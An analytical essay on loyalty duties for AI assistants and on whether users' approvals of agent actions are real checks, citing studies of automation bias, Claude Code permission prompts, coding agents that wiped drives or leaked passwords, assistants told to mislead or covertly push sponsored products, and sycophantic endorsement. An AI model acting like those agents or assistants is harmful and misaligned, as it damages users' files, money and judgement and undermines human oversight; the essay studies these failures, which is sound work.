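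The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers agents that act for users on large online platforms. Such an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The draft goes further than any of the proposals above by barring anyone from waiving or limiting these duties through contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in July, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the duties in the introduced version as non-waivable too, but points out that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization.

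### Whose loyalty, and to which wishes?

Erickson gives two replies to the objection that an assistant is a tool and a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. The first is that assistants, unlike hammers or stoves, guide people through many parts of life and act like advisers. The second is that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy them. The second reply is better because it works even if the assistant is just a tool. If one company trains the model and another runs the assistant, Lange would assign each duty to whichever company controls the matter it concerns.

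A duty to serve people's interests may also conflict with what they want. If Ana asks for the best vape, a protective assistant might refuse to answer. Erickson thinks it should warn her about the risks and then help, and refuse only egregious requests, but admits that it is hard to say where to draw the line.

Lange has a firmer answer, based on good faith. Suppose a provider decides that users would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. It announces the change, explains its reasons, and goes ahead even though it expects engagement to fall. The provider has been loyal, careful and candid, but Lange thinks it has breached good faith, even if it is right about what is good for users, because they never authorized it to impose its view. However, good faith gives providers wide freedom in how they first design an assistant, so it wouldn't stop one from selling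 an assistant that is bossy from the first day. That seems tolerable as long as people can easily choose a different one.

The U.S. Senate draft handles this problem less well. Read literally, its ban on foreseeable harm could stop an assistant from ordering the vape or making a risky investment that Ana fully understands. The draft also forbids acting against her directions, so a regulator would have to decide which rule takes priority, and her consent couldn't settle that.

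Another difficulty is that the duty of loyalty itself makes an exception for consent. The definition that Erickson quotes rules out self-dealing "without the beneficiary's consent". The provider could therefore tell Ana about its commission on the savings product, ask her to approve it, and receive the same automatic yes as before. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and alternatives if they dislike the terms. Dependent users tend to lack these, so the duty of loyalty seems to leave the problem of valid approval unsolved.

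The Senate draft avoids this by making the duties impossible to waive, but that also restricts people who can look after themselves. The retired bookkeeper might prefer a cheaper assistant funded by commissions, and be quite capable of ignoring its recommendations. Lange avoids the problem by requiring a provider to eliminate or neutralize a conflict of interest, or stop the activity, whatever the user has agreed to. But neutralizing the conflict means keeping the provider's interest in engagement from influencing what the assistant learns in training, which Lange admits is difficult with current methods.

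Refusing to accept waivers seems justified for commissions on large transactions that are hard to reverse. Consenting by mistake is very costly in those cases, and an honest provider can charge Ana a fee instead. The case for refusing is much weaker for a small referral fee on a television she can return.

Enforcement is a more practical worry. Lange acknowledges that Lina Khan and David Pozen, who criticized the information-fiduciary proposal, doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale and feared that it would displace stronger rules. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, because users usually can't see breaches of loyalty and each person's loss is small. Ana, for example, won't sue over a better savings account that she never heard about. The Senate draft would help by counting each affected user as a separate violation when the Federal Trade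 Commission sets a fine, which would make it expensive to steer thousands of people even slightly wrong. But someone still has to discover the steering, so enforcement depends heavily on the records and outside reviews that the proposals call for.

### What duties can't decide

Approval protects users from bad actions and also gives permission. Duties on the provider can replace much of that protection, as can automated checks that stop harmful actions without asking the user. But neither gives permission, and even a perfectly loyal provider needs permission before it spends Ana's money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about doctors whose supervisors watch them so closely that they couldn't get away with mistreating anyone. Most people think these doctors still have to let their patients decide.

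The proposals mostly supplement user approval rather than replace it. Genasci Smith and colleagues would still require informed consent before a company used people's data for anything beyond their instructions, and affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions. Under the Senate draft, a user would still have to authorize the agent, but the user's approval would no longer excuse disloyal conduct.

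Ana can authorize her assistant to handle some things without asking each time. *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* uses a distinction by the bioethicists Steven Joffe and Robert Truog to explain how far such delegation can go. Patients can leave many choices about means to a doctor, such as which of two anaesthetics to use, but not choices about ends, such as whether to aim for a longer life or a more comfortable one. Some choices of means also involve a patient's values. A blood transfusion is a routine part of surgery for most people but not for a Jehovah's Witness, so the doctor has to ask.

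Choosing which card to pay a bill with is a choice about means, but other decisions are almost entirely about ends. Suppose the assistant drafts a message ending a twenty-year friendship, or suggests that Ana give $18,000 to her nephew. The provider gains nothing either way, so a duty of loyalty doesn't help much. A duty of care would require the assistant to tell Ana how little she would have left after the gift, which nobody did for Dennis Pritler, but it can't determine whether she should make the gift. A fiduciary who considered only her finances would block every large gift, because large gifts leave the giver poorer. The reason to go ahead is that Ana wants her nephew to have the money. If she "wants" this only because the assistant suggested it and she agrees with whatever it suggests, the provider can fulfil every duty it has and still have no decision of hers to carry out.

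Duties on the provider are most useful when people broadly agree on what would be good for the user, as they do about avoiding hidden fees. They are least useful when the answer depends on what the user cares about, as it does in decisions about religion, politics and whom to live with. A user who has come to depend on an assistant emotionally may be asking it about these decisions.

### What the provider may ask of Ana

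Ana's approval of the $40 renewal is valid but makes little difference, because if she has authorized the assistant to manage her subscriptions, it can renew this one without asking. The duty of care might require it to mention that she hasn't opened the subscription since spring.

The provider shouldn't ask her to approve the $18,000 transfer while it profits from the sale. Marks would bar the kickback, and Lange would make the provider remove or neutralize the conflict. Her approval doesn't excuse the provider from a duty she can't waive, however well she understands the product. If the provider gave up its payment, it would still have to check whether she is likely to need the money within five years. It would also need her valid approval, because her plans determine how much access to her savings is worth giving up for a better rate.

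The proposals disagree about how the provider may use Ana's data. The U.S. Senate draft would forbid the tailored offers even if she agreed to them, and probably the training too, since it allows only uses that are reasonably necessary for the services she has delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow both with her informed consent, which again raises the question of whether a dependent user can give it. A flat ban seems right for the offers. Ana gave the assistant information to get her bills paid, and the offers would use it to sell to her. She would lose very little without them. A ban on training is harder to defend, because some users want to help improve a service they rely on, and Wiertz and Boldt's point about choosing what to support applies to them. For training, the provider should have to get Ana's separate, valid consent, and keep her conversations secure whatever she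 decides.

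## Do users examine what they approve?

All four views give the user's approval some role. But asking Ana to approve transfers protects her only if she would refuse a bad one, and her approval shows her own judgement only if it depends on what the request contains. Researchers can test this by planting a harmful request among ordinary ones and measuring the detection rate, the share of harmful requests that people refuse. They have found low detection rates so far, but it is much less clear that dependence is the reason.

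### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems tend to accept the output and discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result: commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them.

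Ana makes a commission error if she agrees to the savings product even though she remembers reading that such products are hard to get out of. She makes an omission error if a subscription doubles in price, the assistant says nothing, and she never looks. An approval request gives her a chance to avoid the commission error but not the omission error, because the assistant never asks her about things it has overlooked.

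*Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research that predates language models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarize studies of aviation and task monitoring in which people missed problems that an automated system hadn't flagged and acted on its incorrect advice. They attribute this to people either overlooking signs of an error or thinking the system's judgement is better than their own. That belief is often true. If an assistant is right 99 times out of 100 and its user is right 90 times, deferring to the assistant is sensible, though it will occasionally go badly wrong.

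Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%. These results suggest that the retired bookkeeper would still miss many of an assistant's mistakes, though she would probably catch more than Ana.

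Bengio and colleagues report a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Approval screens usually make rejecting more work too, because a user can approve with one tap but has to finish the task some other way after rejecting.

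### Advice from language models

Recent experiments have found the same bias in people who get advice from language models, including people with training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

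The doctors offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so the gap was probably larger in the three with flawed advice. The doctors could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

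The psychologists Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides one's own judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their three experiments, in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI assistant. Accurate advice improved their performance, but faulty advice made them less accurate than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer.

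Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the assistant followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They rejected about 20% of the bad advice and 7% of the good advice, so their rejections gave some indication of the advice's quality, but not much.

How much people learn from experience with an assistant seems to depend on whether they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers controlled how often the model was right by telling it which answer to argue for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation,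 they came to follow the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, they apparently couldn't tell the two assistants apart, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

Ana gets quick feedback on her bills but may get none on the savings product for five years. These results suggest that if the advice is bad, she is unlikely to notice from the conversation alone.

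In one of the experiments, participants who had feedback recognized that the unhelpful assistant was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. They thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them. If Ana discovers that the transfer was a bad idea, she may also be unable to tell whether her assistant made a mistake or favoured the provider's partner.

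These conversations were short, the participants had no history with the system, and none of their savings were at stake. The conversations show how easily people accept advice. Approving an action is a different task because the user has an explicit opportunity to say no.

### Approving one action at a time

The largest set of figures on approvals comes from Claude Code, an assistant that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts about a single action but reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents.

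Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. The contrast with plans gives this some support, because it shows that users of the same product are willing to say no. But a plan concerns what the user wants done, which the user knows best, while a single command is usually a detail about how to do it. People may also reject a plan only because they want to add something to it.

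Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a bad request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One would expect this pattern from approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as they see more of them.

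The testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused 5% of dangerous commands, barely more than the 3% of single-action prompts that ordinary users of Claude Code refuse. Most of those ordinary prompts are presumably harmless, so a detection rate of 5% is close to no detection at all.

These numbers may not match the detection rate in real work. The testers worked in an environment the vendor set up for the study, so a destructive command couldn't delete their own files. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have encouraged them to finish the task rather than guard a computer that wasn't theirs. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

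Anthropic also had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it was justifying a change to its own product. On most plans, an automated check has replaced individual prompts as the default. This check refused more of the same commands than the testers did. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about security against attacks.

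Still, only a very large correction would turn 13.6% into a good detection rate. The command was clearly dangerous, and the tester only had to read it to know to refuse it.

### What a detection rate does to risk

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its user approves all 990 harmless ones. Before review, the chance that a request is harmful is 1%. If the user detects and refuses 13.6% of harmful requests, they approve 8.64 of the 10 on average, and the chance that an approved request is harmful is 8.64 out of 998.64, or about 0.87%. If the user detects and refuses 90%, they approve one harmful request on average, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

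If a share *p* of requests is harmful and users detect a share *d* of those, an approved request is harmful with probability *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). When harmful requests are rare, this is very close to *p*(1 − *d*), so a user who catches 13.6% of harmful requests reduces the risk by only about 13.6%.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Chance that an approved request is harmful |
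|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Catches 5% of harmful requests | 999.5 | 9.5 | 0.95% |
| Catches 13.6% | 998.6 | 8.6 | 0.87% |
| Catches 90% | 991 | 1 | 0.10% |
| Catches all of them | 990 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses 3% of all requests at random | 970 | 9.7 | 1% |

A high approval rate by itself doesn't prove that users examine what they approve. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these requests, and someone who never looks would approve 100%. Someone who refuses 3% at random would approve fewer than the perfect reviewer but provide no protection. Claude Code's 97% approval rate is consistent with excellent review if 3% of the prompts deserved refusal, but it is also consistent with random clicking. Telling these apart requires knowing which requests were bad. The planted command is known to be bad, so the response to it is more informative than millions of ordinary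 approvals.

Someone who approves a planted command that is clearly dangerous would probably have approved almost anything that appeared at that moment. Under autonomous authorization, this counts against their approvals even when all the requests are harmless. Trust-based consent could still make the approvals valid, but the protection then has to come from the user's grounds for trust, since their review provides none.

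Each tester saw only one planted command, so the average detection rate doesn't show which users' approvals are reliable. Perhaps 14% of the testers read every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps every tester read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a minority of users give approvals that reflect real judgement and the others' reflect almost none, while in the second, no user's approval is reliable.

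### When people say they look

Programmers' accounts suggest that they examine some requests and approve others with little or no scrutiny. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

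About 77% of respondents said they check more closely when a request would write or delete something or give the assistant more privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine or the user is too rushed to notice that it looks unusual. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the code.

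People probably overstate how carefully they read. Almost half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, but only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. These were different groups doing different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 volunteers said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

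Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than preference, so a tool shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically. If Ana's assistant started renewing everything without asking because she had approved 50 renewals in a row, it would turn approvals she may never have considered into a standing permission.

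### Looking without finding the problem

Some people examine an assistant's work and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants short programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed all the checks the researchers supplied. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

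Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71, so the failures weren't mostly due to laziness. But in 23 tasks this checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those they looked at it but didn't see what it meant. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

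If Ana asked her assistant to check its own recommendation, a log would make this look like real scrutiny too.

The share of defects fixed rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often participants used AI agents had no measurable effect. This fits the earlier distinction between the bookkeeper and the user who no longer knows which bank holds her mortgage. If the result holds in larger groups, frequent use is less of a danger than being unable to do the work oneself.

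Participants seemed to be more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. When a hidden defect came directly after a task in which the agent's code had obviously failed, they fixed it 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it once out of 11. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it is right, people who use an assistant that is nearly always correct will rarely be prompted to stay alert.

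### When the request hides its effects

In other cases, even careful reading wouldn't have helped, because the request left out the important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, agents had caused confirmed harm, such as wiping entire drives, destroying personal documents or leaking passwords. The rest demonstrated an attack or identified a weakness.

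Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, someone had let actions go ahead without individual approval, often by switching on a mode with no approval prompts. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems. The researchers think the two are connected, because a long series of prompts that users can't interpret drives them to allow everything. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

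Approval prompts are often uninformative because they show the command and not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup file looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. A command to build a program may trigger a hidden script that reads the user's private keys. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format.

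Ana's savings transfer has the same fault. She could read "an account with a better rate" three times without learning about the five-year lock-up.

Approving an action without understanding it is especially harmful when the result can't be undone. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the files were recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but in the cases where their awareness was known, 10% found out only later and 8% remained unaware.

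These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people write about an agent that deleted their work and hardly anyone writes about a prompt they read and refused. The user usually wasn't the only weak point. The model's mistakes contributed to the failure in 168 reports, and faults in the software that runs the model and enforces its permissions contributed in 218. The reports do show that the failures Anthropic produced in an artificial setting also happen to people working with real files.

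### Fatigue, poor information and dependence

Users may approve something without examining it because they are tired, have poor information or depend on the assistant. These causes look the same in a log of approvals, but they have different remedies.

Fatigue comes from the number of requests, so the obvious remedy is to ask less often. It should ease after a break, and it affects the bookkeeper as well as Ana. Poor information is a fault in the request, so even a rested expert would miss the problem. The remedy is to describe the action better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a redesign of this kind, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests rules that users set in advance.

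Dependence is part of the user's situation, so fewer and clearer requests would do little for someone who is afraid to refuse. A dependent user might read a clear request unhurried and still approve it for practical, informational or emotional reasons.

Most of the evidence concerns fatigue and poor information rather than dependence. Anthropic measured how detection changed over a session, which bears on fatigue, but its testers had no reason to depend on an assistant they were using for a paid study. Even someone who has clicked through 50 prompts in an afternoon could stop using the assistant the next day. Zhong and colleagues classified problems with the prompts and the review process but didn't assess how much users needed their agents. Jones and colleagues varied the feedback and the assistant's track record, but people had only five short conversations with it.

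A few results bear more directly on dependence. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that people with more trust in AI surrendered to it more. But trust may not have caused the surrender. People who dislike thinking hard also surrendered more, and they might come to trust AI because it spares them the effort. In Salerno and colleagues' study, respondents became less careful as they grew familiar with their tools. This could reflect dependence, fatigue, or a justified belief that the tools are reliable.

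Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. Loss of skill contributes to dependence, but the figure doesn't show that the doctors also accepted more bad suggestions. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of long-term evidence as a main obstacle to judging how sustained use affects people's autonomy.

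Nobody has yet shown that dependent users examine requests less carefully than other people do. The low detection rates come mostly from people who weren't especially dependent. This weakens the case for treating dependent users' approvals as uniquely suspect, but it gives little reason to trust those approvals. A dependent user like Ana faces the same fatigue and vague requests as everyone else, and her dependence may add to the problem.

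It's also unclear how far results from programming apply to Ana. Programmers approve many technical commands in a row, while a request to move $18,000 is rare and uses ordinary words, so she would probably give it more attention than the testers gave their fiftieth prompt. But the programmers knew a lot about the subject of the requests, and Ana knows little about savings products.

### What a test of dependence would need

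A study would first have to measure dependence, not just hours of use. It could test whether people can pay a bill or explain a bank letter without the assistant, ask who else they consult about money, and estimate how long they would take to switch to another service.

Such a study would also have to vary dependence, because people who come to depend on an assistant may already have been less careful or less interested in money. Jones and colleagues showed that researchers can randomly assign an assistant's track record, and a longer study could randomly assign how much people delegate. For six months, one group would let an assistant handle all their household bills, while another group would use the same assistant but do the work themselves every fourth week. If the groups later differed in how well they detected bad requests, loss of practice would be a likely cause.

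To rule out the other explanations, the researchers would have to show everyone the same number of requests, with the same wording, and present the important ones before people got tired. They would need to plant several harmful requests per person, over weeks, to find out whether a few people catch most of them or everyone catches a few. They would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because someone who refuses everything would catch every harmful request but get no use from the assistant.

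Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose dependence cut the detection rate from 14% to 7%. With one planted request per person, researchers would need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Planting several requests per person would reduce that number somewhat.

The form of dependence also matters. To test informational dependence, researchers could give some participants an independent summary of the request and see whether they refuse more often. For practical dependence, they could guarantee some participants that refusing won't affect the service. For emotional dependence, they could present the request on a plain screen instead of in the assistant's voice. If only the guarantee changed people's answers, they had probably understood the request but been afraid to refuse it.

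For the same reason, the researchers should record what people notice separately from what they do. After each planted request, they could ask participants to describe what they approved and say whether anything about it bothered them. A user who missed the five-year lock-up needs a better explanation or source, but no explanation will help one who saw it, disliked it and approved anyway.

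## Does dependence change what users want and decide?

Planted requests test whether users catch something plainly bad. They reveal little about a user who understands a request and approves it because the assistant has changed what she believes or cares about. If Ana's assistant has told her for months that sensible people put their savings out of reach, she may think the five-year lock-up is a good feature.

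A user's approval can still be valid if an assistant has shaped her values, since friends and family shape people's values all the time. But defenders of autonomous authorization need to know whether the assistant's influence amounts to control. The legal presumption of influence also makes most sense if dependence often affects people's decisions.

### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this question, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper describes a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

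Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't really hold that view, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

The researchers looked for potential distortion of each kind, and for four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

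| | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
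| Authority projection | The user submits to the assistant as a supreme authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on the assistant | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't function without the assistant | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

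About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Anthropic's figure for business and finance is about 1.2%, so Ana is in one of the safer areas if she mostly asks her assistant about bills.

The potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of the amplifying factors, especially reliance and vulnerability. This is the most direct evidence that dependence goes together with changed decisions, but the same model rated both the amplifying factors and the potential for distortion from the same transcript. Part of the association is also true by definition, because the definitions overlap. Someone who routes many problems through the assistant counts as reliant, and someone who leaves many decisions to it scores high on action distortion potential.

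The ratings are also rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

These rates are per conversation, not per person, so they don't show that very few dependent users have a problem. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who has five conversations a day would have one about every nine months, the time it takes to reach 1,300 conversations. More likely, a small group of people has most of the severe cases. The rates give even less support to the claim that most dependent users are under undue influence, because severe cases are rare and the researchers didn't follow individual users from one conversation to the next.

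### Potential, harm and deference

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript seldom reveals what someone really values. They give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. This control creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers in their best interest.

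Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. There were no signs of actual value judgment distortion. These rates are probably underestimates, because a user who acts on bad advice may not realize it was bad or may never return to report it. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, actual harm was more common when the amplifying factors were stronger, especially authority projection and attachment.

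On this view, deferring to an assistant is harmful only when it leads the user to false beliefs, to judgments she doesn't really share, or to actions that don't fit her values. Children deferring to their parents isn't harm in itself, and neither is an adult choosing to let someone else take charge. Losing a skill isn't necessarily harm either, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse at living by their values. So Ana's forgetting which account pays the electricity bill is little evidence of harm by itself. This view allows for consent based on trust, though a user who knowingly leaves a value-laden decision to the assistant would still be counted in the figures for potential.

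Most of the users in these conversations asked questions like "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer, without the assistant pressuring them. Anthropic concludes that they were voluntarily giving up their judgment and that Claude was going along with it. This fits the gradual substitution that Xu and colleagues describe much better than it fits manipulation. A critic could therefore argue more convincingly that these users' approvals reflect mere compliance than that they reflect control.

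### Why satisfaction is poor evidence

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Such conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

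The pattern partly reversed when there were signs of actual harm. Users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. But they still gave above-average ratings when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Experiments on flattery provide some of the missing evidence. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other humans did. They then had 800 people talk with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives. For some, the chatbot affirmed what they had done, and for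 others it disapproved.

On seven-point scales, people who used the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher, and reported being 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. In another experiment, with 801 participants, flattery had about the same effect on people's judgments whether they thought the reply came from an AI or a human, though they trusted the AI less.

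This experiment compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from people disliking criticism. It also measured people's intention to return, which is much weaker than dependence. But it shows that a conversation can make someone's judgment worse, by the standards of most outsiders, while making them like and trust the adviser more.

If approval ratings can rise as independence falls, they can't show whether a user's approvals are valid, because people also give high ratings to good advice. Training on such ratings may not fix the problem. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and used a standard preference model, which scores answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 candidates. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

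### Heavy use and emotional dependence

Users who enjoy an assistant may spend more time with it, but it is less clear that spending more time makes them dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured emotional dependence on a five-point scale that covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot.

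People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable. The association was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But the MIT and OpenAI researchers didn't assign how much time each person spent. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), their preregistered questions were about voice and topic, which they assigned at random. Heavy use may have caused dependence, or people who were becoming attached may have talked more. Dependence early in the study strongly predicted dependence at the end.

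Few of these participants resembled a user who confides in an assistant every evening. On average they used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day and scored 1.45 out of 5 for dependence after the first week. But among heavy users, those the researchers told to discuss impersonal topics became more dependent than those who could talk about anything. So Ana might become attached to a household assistant that she uses mostly for bills.

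Fang and colleagues didn't test decisions, so their results leave open whether emotionally dependent people are more likely to approve what a chatbot suggests.

### Assistants with something to sell

Experiments on steering have found large effects on the decisions of people who aren't dependent on AI assistants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest.

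| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The chat format made little difference, but the instruction to persuade more than doubled the share. The share fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when participants saw the labels, a drop small enough to be due to chance. This fits what Greubel and colleagues found when they disclosed a bank's interest. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot said they had noticed any bias.

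The chatbots' most successful tactics seem to have been raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. An assistant could steer Ana the same way just by dwelling on the drawbacks of ordinary accounts, without saying anything false or even enthusiastic about the partner's savings product.

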